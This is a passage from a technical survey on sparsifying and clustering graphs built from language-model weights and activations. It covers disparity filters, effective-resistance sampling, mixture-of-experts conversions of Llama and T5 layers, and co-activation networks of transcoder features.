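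The table lists the main rules. A cut here is the total weight of the edges between a set of nodes and all other nodes.

| Method | An edge stays if | Work | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global threshold | its weight exceeds one fixed value | One pass over the edges | None for any node or cut |
| Strongest k per node | it is among the k heaviest edges at either end | One pass, with a short list for each node | Every node keeps at least k edges |
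| Disparity filter | it carries an improbably large share of the weight at either end | Two passes | A known rate of false positives, if the null model is right |
| Uniform sampling | a random draw picks it, with equal chances for all edges | One random number per edge at most | Every cut is right on average |
| Effective-resistance sampling | a random draw picks it, with better chances for edges that have few detours | Many linear systems, or two passes on a dense graph | Every cut is within a factor of 1 ± ε |

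### Keeping the heaviest edges

A global threshold is the simplest rule, but it disconnects nodes whose edges are all light. Suppose the weights in graph A follow a bell curve and the threshold keeps the heaviest 1%. A typical neuron keeps about 82 of its 8,192 edges. A neuron whose weights are 20% smaller than usual keeps about ten, and one whose weights are half the usual size almost certainly keeps none. In Llama, the size of a neuron's weights is partly arbitrary. Doubling the input weights that bypass the nonlinear step and halving the output weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it changes which edges pass the threshold. Neurons without edges are also a problem during spectral clustering, which can return each of them as a perfect group.

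Keeping the k strongest edges of each node avoids this. With k = 50, graph A would have at most 30 million edges, and no neuron would lose all of its connections. However, k is the same for every node, so a neuron with three dominant connections also keeps 47 unimportant ones, and a neuron with thousands of equally important connections loses nearly all of them.

The disparity filter lets the number of edges vary from node to node. Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009), in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, compare each edge with what chance would produce at its own node. Their null model divides the node's total weight among its edges at random, like a stick broken at random points. If node i has $k_i$ edges with total weight $s_i$, the chance that a given edge receives at least the observed weight $w_{ij}$ is

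$$\alpha_{ij}=\left(1-\frac{w_{ij}}{s_i}\right)^{k_i-1}$$

The edge stays if this value is below a chosen level α at either end. On a network of 1,078 US airports, α = 0.05 kept 17% of the edges, 66% of the airports and 83% of the passenger traffic. A global threshold that kept as many edges or as much traffic lost most of the airports. In a toy example from *backbone* (2022), which describes an R package for such filters, a global threshold at the average edge weight hid the network's hub-and-spoke structure, while the disparity filter preserved it.

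Graph A may gain little from the filter. For a node with thousands of edges, the formula is close to $e^{-w/\bar w}$, where $\bar w$ is the node's average edge weight. At α = 0.05, the filter therefore keeps only edges at least about three times as heavy as the average. If all neurons have normally distributed weights of similar size, the filter is equivalent to a global threshold that keeps 1.7% of the edges, or 63 million. Serrano and colleagues warn that the filter may do no better than a global threshold when weights are not very uneven or not correlated around each node.

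The filter also tends to produce centralized networks with weak communities, according to the textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021). For example, few of New York's links are unusually strong for New York, but almost all of them are the strongest links of the small towns at the other end, so the filter keeps them. A residual coordinate with weights four times the usual size would similarly keep its edges to more than half of the neurons it connects to, and those neurons would then all share a hub. The z-score cut-off that Shilov and colleagues used on Llama's co-attribution graph is also a statistical filter, but it compares counts of shared prompts instead of shares of a node's weight.

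### Sampling edges at random

Uniform sampling keeps each edge with the same probability and divides the surviving weights by that probability, so that every cut has the right weight on average. On a sparse graph, this can leave many nodes with no edges. If one edge in a hundred survives, a node with five edges has a 95% chance of losing them all, while a neuron in graph A keeps about 82 and is almost never isolated. Uneven weights add noise because the sample may miss a few heavy edges that strongly affect the estimate. With normally distributed weights, uniform sampling needs about 57% more edges to estimate a cut as accurately as sampling in proportion to weight.

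A better rule gives an edge a higher chance of being kept if the graph has few other routes between its ends. Spielman and Srivastava (2008), in *Graph Sparsification by Effective Resistances*, treat the graph as an electrical network in which each edge is a resistor with resistance 1/w. The effective resistance R of an edge is the voltage between its ends when one unit of current enters at one end and leaves at the other. In the example of two triangles joined by one edge, the joining edge is the only route between its ends, so its effective resistance is 1. Within a triangle, current can also flow through the other two edges, which lowers the effective resistance of each edge to 2/3.

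Spielman and Srivastava draw q edges with replacement, choosing edge e with probability $p_e$ proportional to $w_eR_e$. Each draw adds $w_e/(qp_e)$ to the edge's weight in the new graph. In the example, every draw picks the bridge with probability 1/5 and each triangle edge with probability 2/15. They proved that, for large graphs, on the order of $n\log n/\varepsilon^2$ draws are enough to have, with probability at least one half,

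$$(1-\varepsilon)\,x^{T}Lx\;\le\;x^{T}\tilde Lx\;\le\;(1+\varepsilon)\,x^{T}Lx\qquad\text{for every }x$$

Here L = D − A is the Laplacian of the original graph, without the normalization used in spectral clustering, and $\tilde L$ is the Laplacian of the sparse graph. If x is 1 on a group of nodes and 0 elsewhere, then $x^TLx$ is the weight of the cut around that group. The inequality therefore applies to every cut, and it also keeps every eigenvalue of the Laplacian within the same factor.

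The bound does not depend on the number of edges in the original graph, so dense graphs benefit most. The logarithm is avoidable in principle. According to *Towards Resistance Sparsifiers* (2015), every graph has a sparsifier of this quality with on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ edges, and no better bound is possible.

### Resistances in dense graphs

Computing effective resistances exactly requires work that grows as n³. Spielman and Srivastava approximate them by solving a number of linear systems that grows with log n, which takes nearly linear time in theory but can still be slow in practice. *Demystifying Graph Sparsification Algorithms in Graph Properties Preservation* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that computing effective resistances took 990 seconds for a protein network with 39.6 million edges. At the same speed per edge, graph A would take about 26 hours.

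A dense graph offers a shortcut. von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, showed that in large, well-connected graphs

$$R_{uv}\approx\frac{1}{d_u}+\frac{1}{d_v}$$

where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the weighted degrees of the two nodes. Current leaving u divides among all of u's edges, which act as parallel resistors with a combined resistance of $1/d_u$. The same happens in reverse at v. In between there are so many routes that they add almost no resistance.

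Their bound on the relative error is

$$\frac{w_{\max}}{d_{\min}}\left(\frac{1}{1-\lambda_2}+2\right)$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest edge weight, $d_{\min}$ the smallest degree, and $\lambda_2$ the second-largest eigenvalue of $D^{-1}A$. For graph A with equal weights and no skip edges, $d_{\min}$ is 8,192 and $\lambda_2$ is cos(π/64), so the formula is off by at most 10%. Von Luxburg and colleagues exclude bipartite graphs, whose nodes fall into two sets with edges only between the sets. Graph A without its skip edges is such a graph, but a short calculation gives the same bound for resistances there. Uneven weights raise $w_{\max}$ and loosen the bound.

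Spielman and Srivastava proved that if the estimated resistances are wrong by a factor of up to α, the guarantee still holds with αε in place of ε. An analyst can therefore compute the degrees in one pass over graph A and sample the edges in another, without solving any linear systems. If all weights were equal, the sampling probabilities would hardly differ between edges, and uniform sampling would work almost as well.

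The same approximation shows that effective resistance is a poor guide to communities in a dense graph. Von Luxburg and colleagues studied random graphs with two planted communities and proved that, as the graph grows, travel times between nodes stop depending on which community they belong to. The resistance of an edge in graph A is therefore almost useless for telling whether the edge lies inside a community or between two. In the two-triangle graph, by contrast, the bridge has the highest resistance of any edge.

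### How many edges graph A needs

Graph A has 593,920 nodes, so $n\log n$ is about 7.9 million with natural logarithms. Leaving out constants, ε = 0.5 requires about 32 million edges, 119 times fewer than the original 3.76 billion. The sparse graph would take about half a gigabyte. The theorem multiplies this edge count by nine and by an unspecified constant, so a strict guarantee needs more edges.

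An error of 50% is far too large for this problem, though. The cut around a single node is its degree, so the degrees may also be wrong by a factor of 1 ± ε. In the worst case, the share of a group's edge weight that leaves it could appear three times as large as it is, or a third as large. In the small MNIST classifiers, training lowered the n-cut by only about 3.5% relative to shuffled weights. Since the n-cut can be off by about 2ε, detecting a difference that small requires ε near 0.02. At that ε, the bound is about 20 billion edges, five times as many as graph A has. Once ε falls below about 0.046, the bound no longer guarantees any reduction in edges.

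Without the logarithm, ε = 0.02 would require 1.5 billion edges, or 40% of the graph. Spielman and Srivastava describe a known construction of this size as too slow to be useful, since it takes on the order of $mn^3/\varepsilon^2$ steps. Running it on graph A would take about 600 million years on the accelerator assumed earlier. Faster constructions now exist, but they would still reduce the number of edges by only a factor of 2.5.

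The bound is this demanding because it covers all cuts at once, whereas the error on one given partition is far smaller. Suppose 71.4% of the edge weight runs between groups, as in the MNIST classifiers. With 32 million edges sampled roughly in proportion to weight, the estimate of that share has a standard error of about 0.01% of its value, about 300 times smaller than the 3.5% effect. About 33,000 sampled edges would bring the standard error down to a tenth of the effect.

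This reply works for scoring a partition chosen beforehand. But a community detection algorithm searches a huge number of partitions for the one that scores best on the sampled graph, so it also picks up accidents of the sampling. With 32 million edges, a node in graph A has about 106 on average. In a purely random graph with that many edges per node, the best division into equal halves cuts about 43% of the edges, compared with 50% for an arbitrary division. Chance alone lowers the cut by 15%, four times the effect of training. An analyst should therefore sparsify the shuffled controls in the same way as the trained network. Scoring the final partitions on the full graph also helps, and takes only one pass over the edges.

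Scoring on the full graph does not correct neurons that ended up in the wrong group. In the earlier example of a neuron with 28% of its edge weight in its own group and 26% in another, the neuron has about 69 edges after sampling. On average, 19 of these lead to its own group and 18 to the other. The wrong group would look at least as good a fit in about four cases out of ten. A few sweeps of Leiden on the full graph, starting from the sparse graph's partition, could repair some of these errors.

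Keeping the strongest edges may preserve more of the communities than sampling does, although it has no comparable guarantee. In one MLP layer of the full graph A, two equal groups were detectable if the weights inside and between them differed from the mean by about 0.7%. By the same calculation, the weights must differ by about 10% if 1 edge in 119 is sampled, but only by about 1.4% if the heaviest 1 in 119 are kept, because a small change in weights greatly changes how many exceed a high threshold. This assumes that the weights follow a bell curve and that large and small weights differ between groups in the same proportion. If large weights are mostly noise, the advantage disappears. The n-cut of the heaviest edges is also not an estimate of the original n-cut.

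### Communities in ordinary sparsified graphs

Chen and colleagues compared 12 sparsifiers on 14 real graphs with up to 57 million edges, removing between 10% and 90% of the edges. They ran Louvain on the full and sparse graphs and measured how well the partitions agreed. Agreement fell as they removed more edges. Two Louvain runs on the same full graph did not agree perfectly either, so not every difference comes from the missing edges.

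K-Neighbor, which draws k edges for each node with probability proportional to weight, was the best method overall. Effective-resistance sampling and several other methods that choose edges separately around each node also did well. The worst were two methods that rank all edges together by how many neighbours their ends share, because they leave many nodes without edges. Uniform sampling had a similar problem on a co-authorship network, where the graph broke up and Louvain found too many communities.

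*Structure-Preserving Sparsification Methods for Social Networks* (2016) tested how well Louvain recovered known communities in synthetic networks after a sparsifier removed some of the edges. Removing less than 20% of the edges made little difference. When the sparsifier removed more than 50%, recovery declined unless it selected edges separately around each node. In some cases sparsification improved recovery. Louvain had missed small communities in the full graph, probably because of the resolution limit, but found them after the sparsifier removed many of the edges between them.

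*TopoBudget* (Shen, 2026) scores each edge by the share of neighbours its two ends have in common. It first keeps a spanning tree of the highest-scoring edges. For any score threshold, removing the lower-scoring edges from this tree leaves the same groups of nodes connected as removing them from the full graph. The method then adds edges inside the communities that one Leiden run found on the full graph, until it reaches a set number of edges. On six real networks, it preserved communities better under Louvain than other methods with the same connectivity guarantee, and it ran much faster than effective-resistance sampling. But it needs a partition of the full graph first, so it saves time only when analysts cluster the same graph repeatedly. It also favours edges that support the first partition, so later agreement with that partition is weak evidence that the communities are real.

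These results transfer poorly to graph A. Many of the methods score an edge by the neighbours its two ends share. Apart from skip edges, every edge in graph A joins a neuron to a coordinate, so its ends share no neighbours except one created by a skip edge. These methods therefore give all edges practically the same score and cannot distinguish between them. K-Neighbor and effective-resistance sampling still work because they use the edge weights.

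The networks also differ in density. The co-authorship network averages fewer than seven edges per node, so removing 90% of them breaks it into fragments. Graph A would still have over 1,200 edges per node after the same cut. The benchmarks therefore overstate the risk of fragmentation, but they probably understate the risk of losing weak communities, since communities in ordinary social networks tend to be much stronger than those in the trained classifiers.

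### One percent of the connections in language models

A recent experiment on language models seems at first to show that extreme sparsification is harmless. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of the hidden state at one layer (768 to 5,120, depending on the model), not the MLP neurons counted in graph A. For each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, they recorded every coordinate's value at each token and calculated the correlation between every pair of coordinates, which gave one complete graph per text and about 10,000 graphs per model.

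Zheng and colleagues then trained a simple predictor, called a probe, to estimate from the graph how well the model had predicted the text. On new texts, probes trained on complete graphs explained 85% to 91% of the variance in three small models, while probes trained on the activations explained 39% to 43%. Removing the weakest 90% of the correlations hardly changed the result, and with only 1% left, the probe still explained over 60%. For the larger models, up to Qwen2.5-14B, they used sparse graphs throughout, and the probes explained up to 91% of the variance.

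The largest complete graph in the experiment has about 13 million distinct pairs, less than 1/270 of the number of edges in graph A. The experiment shows that sparse graphs of a single layer are useful in models with billions of parameters, but it did not involve a graph with billions of edges.

It also doesn't show that communities survive the pruning. The probe predicts only one number for each text, and many kinds of information could be enough to predict it. If all correlations became slightly stronger whenever a text was difficult for the model, almost any 1% of them would predict the difficulty, even if the pruning had erased every community. Zheng and colleagues say that they have not yet identified modularity in these graphs.

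Hubs offer another explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that in two Qwen models, nearly 40 of the 50 coordinates with the highest degrees in the average graph were hubs for every text. Setting the best-connected 1% of coordinates in a middle layer to zero reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 45% to 70%, while setting a random 1% to zero reduced it by less than 1%. If the hubs have most of the strongest correlations, a global threshold would keep their edges and discard those that hold smaller groups together.

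A direct test would be to run Leiden on the complete graph and on the strongest 1% of its edges, then compare the two partitions with the adjusted Rand index. Repeated runs on the complete graph would show how much the partitions differ without pruning. With 13 million edges, each run should take seconds, but the analyst would first have to decide how to treat negative correlations.

### Training the network to be sparse

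All of these methods remove edges from the graph but leave the model unchanged, so the weights those edges represent still affect its output. Training a network with few nonzero weights avoids this mismatch, because the sparse graph then contains every weight the model uses.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI compared their weight-sparse transformers with ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they pruned both kinds of model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

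If 99.9% of the weights in a model with Llama's dimensions were zero, its graph A would have about 3.8 million edges, or 13 per node, and Leiden could probably partition it in seconds. But a model with so few nonzero weights would probably be much less capable than Llama, and sparse training would add far more computation than the faster clustering would save.

Small circuits also don't necessarily form separate communities. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* notes that a single weight can be part of many circuits and contribute differently to each. A partition has to divide such overlapping circuits.

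For existing models, Gao and colleagues tried "bridges", linear maps that convert the internal state of a dense model into that of a sparse one and back. They trained the bridges together with the sparse model so that a mixture of layers from both could still predict text. An analyst could partition the sparse model and then use the bridges to study how a community's activity affects the dense one. However, the bridges convert the state passed between layers, so a community in the sparse model corresponds to directions in the dense model's residual stream, not to a particular set of its neurons.

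## Partitioning language models one layer at a time

Another way to keep the graph small is to partition each layer separately. On image classifiers, this gave groups about as good as those from partitioning the whole network. Researchers have partitioned language models this way to split feed-forward layers into blocks that the model can skip, and to study how the units of a layer are organized.

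### The cost of one layer

A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, which form about 103 million pairs. At four bytes per pair, a co-activation graph of the layer takes 0.41 GB, or 0.82 GB as a full square table. The 32 layers have 3.3 billion within-layer pairs in total, compared with 105 billion pairs when those between layers are included. A program can process the layers one at a time.

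Building the graph means multiplying the activations of every pair of neurons for each token and adding the products to the table. On the accelerator assumed earlier, doing this for a million tokens would take about two seconds per layer, or about a minute for the whole model. Running the model on those tokens to record the activations would take nearly three minutes. At the rate Staudt and Meyerhenke measured for parallel Louvain, partitioning one layer would take about five seconds, though weak communities could make it much slower.

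A model with L layers of f neurons has about Lf²/2 within-layer pairs, so the work grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of their width. Even in Llama 3 405B, which has 53,248 neurons per layer, the graph of one layer has 1.4 billion pairs and takes 5.7 GB, which fits on an ordinary graphics card.

### Splitting a layer into experts

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) started from the observation that most neurons are inactive on most inputs. They studied T5, a family of language models whose neurons output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. In a version with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. If the active neurons were concentrated in a few groups, called experts, the model could run only those groups. This would turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts without training a new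 one.

Splitting a layer into experts does no harm as long as every expert runs, because the layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. *MLPMoE* (Novikov, 2025) split the layers of models with up to eight billion parameters without any clustering, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, changed by less than 0.05%. How the neurons are grouped therefore matters only when the model skips some experts.

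Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of forming experts of 32 neurons each. The first clusters neurons by their input weights, assuming that neurons with similar weights respond to the same inputs. Ordinary k-means would produce clusters of unequal size, so they used balanced k-means, which assigns the same number of neurons to each cluster while minimising the total distance between neurons and their cluster centres. Finding the best assignment exactly takes on the order of n³ steps for a layer of n neurons, or 3 × 10¹² per round for one Llama layer. Requiring equal sizes can therefore make the work grow with the cube of the layer's width instead of its square. For models like Llama, whose neurons have two sets of input weights, *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) clusters only the weights that feed the nonlinear step.

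The second way partitions a co-activation graph. The weight of the edge between neurons n and m is

$$w_{nm}=\sum_x h_n(x)\,h_m(x)$$

where $h_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron n on input x, and the sum covers only inputs on which both neurons are active. A partitioning algorithm by Karypis and Kumar merges strongly connected neurons into larger nodes and divides the resulting small graph in two. It then swaps nodes between the halves to reduce the edges that cross, restores the original neurons and swaps again. Seven rounds of halving give the 128 experts of a layer in the 700-million-parameter model.

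A small network called a router then predicts from each input which experts will be most active. Training it took several minutes per layer on one graphics card. With 10% to 30% of the neurons running, the converted models kept over 95% of their original performance. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The three-billion-parameter version kept nearly 98% of its performance on two tasks with 10% of its neurons running.

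### What the grouping contributes

Zhang and colleagues also tested a baseline called a random split, which keeps the neurons in their stored order. That order is arbitrary, so the split amounts to a single random partition. The table shows the accuracy of the 700-million-parameter model with 20% of its neurons running. MNLI tests whether a model can identify how two sentences are related, and RACE tests reading comprehension. The full model scored 89.5 on MNLI and 81.3 on RACE. The ideal choice of experts uses the true activations, which a real router would not know in advance. The one-neuron router scores each expert by how well the input matches the weights of one neuron chosen at random from that expert.

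| Split | MNLI, ideal choice | MNLI, trained router | MNLI, one-neuron router | RACE, ideal choice | RACE, trained router | RACE, one-neuron router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored order | 87.3 | 84.1 | 36.3 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 29.2 |
| Weight clustering | 88.8 | 87.5 | 36.4 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 41.8 |
| Co-activation graph | 89.1 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 | 79.0 | 54.7 |

When experts are chosen ideally, grouping neurons in their stored order loses only 2.2 points on MNLI and 1.3 on RACE, so most of the retained accuracy does not depend on clustering. This is largely because few neurons are active at once. An MNLI input activates about 100 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and even if these were scattered at random over 128 experts, the 26 experts with the most active neurons would contain more than half of them.

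Clustering matters more when the model has to predict which experts to run. With the trained router, the co-activation split beats stored order by 3.4 points on MNLI and 4.0 on RACE. The one-neuron router gives the best evidence that the co-activation groups are coherent. On MNLI, where guessing would score about 33, it reaches 68.5 with the co-activation split and 36.3 with stored order, so one neuron is quite informative about the rest of its group. Weight clustering does no better than stored order here, which is odd because its groups should contain neurons with similar weights.

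Part of this coherence may reflect only how active the neurons are. The edge weights are raw products, so neurons that are strongly active on most inputs have heavy edges to one another and tend to be grouped together. In the smallest T5 model, the router chose some experts for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%. The inputs that activated the rarely used experts resembled one another, which suggests some specialization, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure this similarity for the random split.

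The co-activation partitions also cut very few edges. On a sentiment task, less than 0.1% of the co-activations in the decoder, the part of the model that writes the answer, crossed between experts, whereas a random split into 128 equal groups would cut about 99%. The decoder may look so modular because it only has to produce a one-word label for this task. Nearly the same neurons may be active every time, and a few experts could hold them all.

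### Conversions of models with seven billion parameters

Newer language models rarely have activations of exactly zero, so skipping neurons loses part of a layer's output. *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) records only the ten most active neurons for each token. It puts the neurons recorded most often into shared experts, which always run, and uses balanced k-means to divide the rest into experts of equal size according to the tokens on which they were recorded. In the main setup for Llama-2-7B, each layer has eight experts of 1,376 neurons, three of them shared.

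This takes little data or time. Pei and colleagues used eight texts of 2,048 tokens each. Building all the experts and routers took four and a half minutes, or about eight seconds per layer, and fine-tuning on four million tokens brought the total to 46 minutes.

The clustering step can treat unrelated neurons as more alike than related ones, because it measures the distance between two neurons by the number of tokens on which just one of them appears. Two neurons that appear on five tokens each, with none in common, differ on ten tokens, while two that appear on 100 tokens each and share 90 of them differ on 20. With ten neurons recorded per token, a neuron in Llama-2-7B appears on only about 15 of the 16,384 tokens on average, so some experts may consist mainly of neurons that are rarely active.

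*DOT-MoE* (Bamba, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) learns the split instead. Each neuron has an adjustable score for every expert. The algorithm turns the scores into fractional memberships, rescales them until each neuron's memberships add up to 1 and each expert holds 128 neurons, then rounds them to assign each neuron to one expert. Training adjusts the scores and the router together to match the output of the original model, whose weights stay fixed. One layer of Llama-3-8B needs 1.6 million scores (14,336 neurons times 112 experts), compared with 103 million pairs in a co-activation graph. But learning the scores takes a full training run, which lasted just under three hours on eight H100 accelerators.

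In *Spectral-MoE*, Broveak, Kubicka and Tambe (2026) reran both methods and added a component that sets how many experts each layer may use for each token. The table compares the perplexity of the converted Llama-2-7B models on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The original model scores between 5.3 and 5.5.

| Conversion | 75% of MLP neurons running | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
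| Pei and colleagues | 5.78 | 7.71 | 12.73 | – |
| Same method, rerun by Broveak and colleagues | – | – | 21.86 | – |
| Bamba and colleagues | – | – | 7.99 | – |
| Same method, rerun by Broveak and colleagues | – | 8.26 | 11.61 | 15.93 |
| Broveak and colleagues, learned split with flexible budgets | – | 7.35 | 10.57 | 14.87 |

Bamba and colleagues describe their setting as running half of the model's parameters. For Llama-2-7B, this means running about a quarter of the MLP neurons, because attention always runs in full.

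The reruns are clearly worse than the published results. Broveak and colleagues had to rebuild the learned method without its original code, and they acknowledge that their version fell short. The choice of text probably matters for the clustering method. Pei and colleagues calibrated and fine-tuned on WikiText-2, which they also tested on. When they used web text instead, perplexity at 75% rose from 5.92 to 7.04. Broveak and colleagues used other text throughout. In their rerun, the clustered model had a perplexity of 736 before fine-tuning, so the split alone preserved very little of the model's performance with only a quarter of the neurons running. Fine-tuning lowered the perplexity to 21.86.

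Accuracy figures can also make the losses look smaller than they are. Bamba and colleagues report that their models keep 90% of the original performance with half of the parameters active. Broveak and colleagues quote scores from that paper for a quarter of the MLP neurons, which are 75% to 80% of the original scores. The 90% figure may include further fine-tuning. The quoted scores are averages over six multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests on which guessing would give about 37.5%, so the converted models keep only 53% to 61% of the original advantage over guessing.

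### Random splits in large models

The evidence on random splits in large models is mixed. To make LLaMA-MoE, Zhu and colleagues (2024) divided the neurons at random and then trained the model on 200 billion tokens. *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025) reports that they compared several ways of splitting and found the random one most effective. With that much training, the model can probably adapt its neurons to any grouping.

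Random splits do badly with little training. Pei and colleagues trained LLaMA-MoE, which splits neurons at random, on the same four million tokens as their own method. With 75% of its neurons running, it scored 25.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a text, where guessing would give 25%. Their own method scored 69.4%. But the LLaMA-MoE baseline looks doubtful, because the same model scored 35.1% on MMLU, where guessing would also give 25%.

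Weight clustering with its own trained router scored almost the same on MMLU, 35.2%. Giving it the router of Pei and colleagues raised this to 37.3%, and their complete method reached 44.0%. The last step changes two things at once, since it clusters neurons by activity and also separates out the shared neurons. Splitting the remaining neurons at random while keeping the shared ones apart would show what the clustering adds, but Pei and colleagues did not test this. (They also state that weight clustering beat the co-activation graph in *MoEfication*, whereas Zhang and colleagues judged the co-activation graph the better of the two.)

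The shared neurons are the more robust finding. Pei and colleagues selected them separately on mathematics, science and computer code, and the selections overlapped by 80% to 86%. If the shared experts held three eighths of the neurons, as in the main setup, random selections would overlap by about 37.5%. A layer therefore seems to have a stable set of neurons that are active on nearly everything. But this finding concerns how often single neurons are active, and is little evidence of which of the other neurons belong together.

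Membership looks much less settled in the learned method. Broveak and colleagues found that in the last 500 steps of training, an average of 8.9% of the neurons outside the shared expert changed experts at each step. The changes nearly stopped only at the very end, when the learning rate approached zero. Some neurons may have switched back and forth between two experts. Three runs from different starting points ended with perplexities between 10.57 and 10.72. Broveak and colleagues did not report whether these runs grouped the same neurons, but the constant reshuffling suggests that many different splits work about equally well.

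An expert can therefore be a convenient unit of computation without having a function of its own. Zhang and colleagues chose 32 neurons per expert as a compromise between the router's workload and accuracy, and made all experts the same size so that they would run efficiently in parallel. A natural community of 300 neurons would have to be split between experts, and a community of ten would share its expert with unrelated neurons.

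### Co-activation networks of transcoder features

A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using many hidden units of which only a few are active at a time. Each hidden unit is a feature, and people can often describe what activates a feature more easily than what activates an ordinary neuron.

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin built a co-activation network for each layer of the 270-million and one-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, Google's open language model. They used 16,384 transcoder features per layer and one million tokens of educational web text, and found communities with Leiden. Each layer has 134 million possible pairs of features, more than the 103 million pairs of neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The amount of computation depends on how many features the transcoder has, so a small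 model can have a larger graph than a big one.

Deng and Jin report that both models share four properties with networks in the brain's cortex: they are modular, they have a few hubs with very many connections, they are "small worlds" in which a few steps connect any two nodes although most ties are local, and they have a mismatch between structural and functional connections. Within the Leiden communities, the networks have a fractal dimension of about 1.35, so doubling the size of the patches used to cover the network reduces the number needed by a factor of about 2.5. This pattern changes at larger distances. The communities and hubs also have recognizable meanings, including word fragments, syntax, semantics and word forms.

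Such results depend on which pairs of features get an edge, and this is difficult to decide for rare features. Suppose each feature is active on 0.1% of a million tokens. Two independent features would then be active on the same token about once. Among 134 million such pairs, chance alone would produce nearly half a million that coincide at least five times, which would seem to indicate a strong tie. A graph built from these ties could contain many accidental edges unless the analyst requires a minimum number of shared tokens.

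Using more data and fewer features reduces this problem. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applies a similar method to models of gene activity, with 4,608 features per layer and four million token positions. It measures each tie by the logarithm of how much more often two features coincide than they would if independent. With 32 features active at each position, two average features would coincide about 190 times by chance, which is enough to measure the excess reliably. Leiden found 6 to 12 modules in each layer, covering at least 96% of the active features. But only 2–3% of the features in a layer matched one in the next, so it would be hard to track a module across layers by its members.

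The number of communities also varies widely when the algorithm is free to choose it. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) built a separate graph of activation correlations at each of 64 points in Llama-3.1-8B, keeping each unit's 20 strongest correlations. Leiden with CPM returned between 6 and 87 communities per layer across all the configurations considered. The units appear to be coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons.

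Findings about transcoder features may partly carry over to neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features in Gemma 3 models each correspond to a single neuron. The other features may combine many neurons, and one neuron may contribute to many features, so partitioning the features does not directly partition the neurons.

Modularity, hubs and fractal dimensions describe only the shape of a graph. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of features influence the model's output. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reproduce their own input, and found groups of co-active features for concepts such as countries and relations such as "capital city". Ablating a group changed the model's answers in predictable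 ways. Amplifying a group made the model answer as if the prompt had named a different country or relation, and combining a relation group with a concept group changed both parts of the answer. These groups came from a handful of prompts about concepts chosen in advance, which makes an effect much easier to find than in a partition of every unit in a layer.

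## Clustering whole weight matrices instead of neurons

Clustering each layer separately removes most of a graph's edges but keeps every neuron as a node. Merging neurons into larger nodes shrinks the graph much further. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) treats each weight matrix as a single node in Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, another chat model based on Llama. Each model has about seven billion parameters.

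Every layer of these models has seven large matrices, four for attention and three for the MLP. With 32 layers, this gives 224 nodes and at most 24,976 edges. These few nodes stand for about 6.5 billion weights, or 29 million weights each. Graph B of the same model, with neurons as nodes, would have about 60 billion edges. (All these counts are calculated from the published layout of Llama 2.)

### From question sets to edges

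Bhandari and colleagues link two weight matrices if both matter for the same skills. To measure this, they build a network whose nodes are 53 cognitive skills, 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, and the matrices.

The skills come from the cognitive science literature and fall into four categories: attention and memory, executive function, language, and social cognition. Bhandari and colleagues took up to 100 questions from each dataset and asked GPT-3.5 which skills each question requires. The entry $S_{ij}$ is the number of questions in dataset j that require skill i.

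The link between datasets and matrices comes from LLM-Pruner, a tool for removing the less useful parts of a language model. It runs the model on a dataset and estimates from the gradients how much the error would change if each weight were zero. The main term of this estimate is the weight times its gradient. The tool then removes the groups of weights with the lowest scores, such as whole attention heads, until it reaches a set share of the model. Bhandari and colleagues repeated this for every dataset, which gave 174 pruned versions of a model. They score matrix k on dataset j as

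$$D_{jk}=\left(1-|\Delta\mathrm{acc}_j|\right)\times\frac{\text{weights of }k\text{ that survive}}{\text{all weights of }k}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{acc}_j$ is the change in accuracy after pruning. If a matrix keeps 70% of its weights and accuracy falls by ten percentage points, its score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

Multiplying the two tables gives B = SD, which links skills directly to matrices. Two further products remove one type of node each:

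$$P^{\text{matrices}}=B^{T}B,\qquad P^{\text{skills}}=BB^{T}$$

In the first network, the edge between two matrices is heavy if they score highly on the same skills. In the second, the edge between two skills is heavy if they depend on the same matrices. Because these networks are dense, Bhandari and colleagues thin them with spectral sparsification, which samples edges at random. They run Louvain 100 times on the matrix network, count how often each pair of matrices lands in the same community, and apply hierarchical clustering to the counts.

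### Where the computation goes

The clustering takes almost no time. The products that build the matrix network take about five million multiply-and-add steps, and 100 Louvain runs on 224 nodes should take seconds at most.

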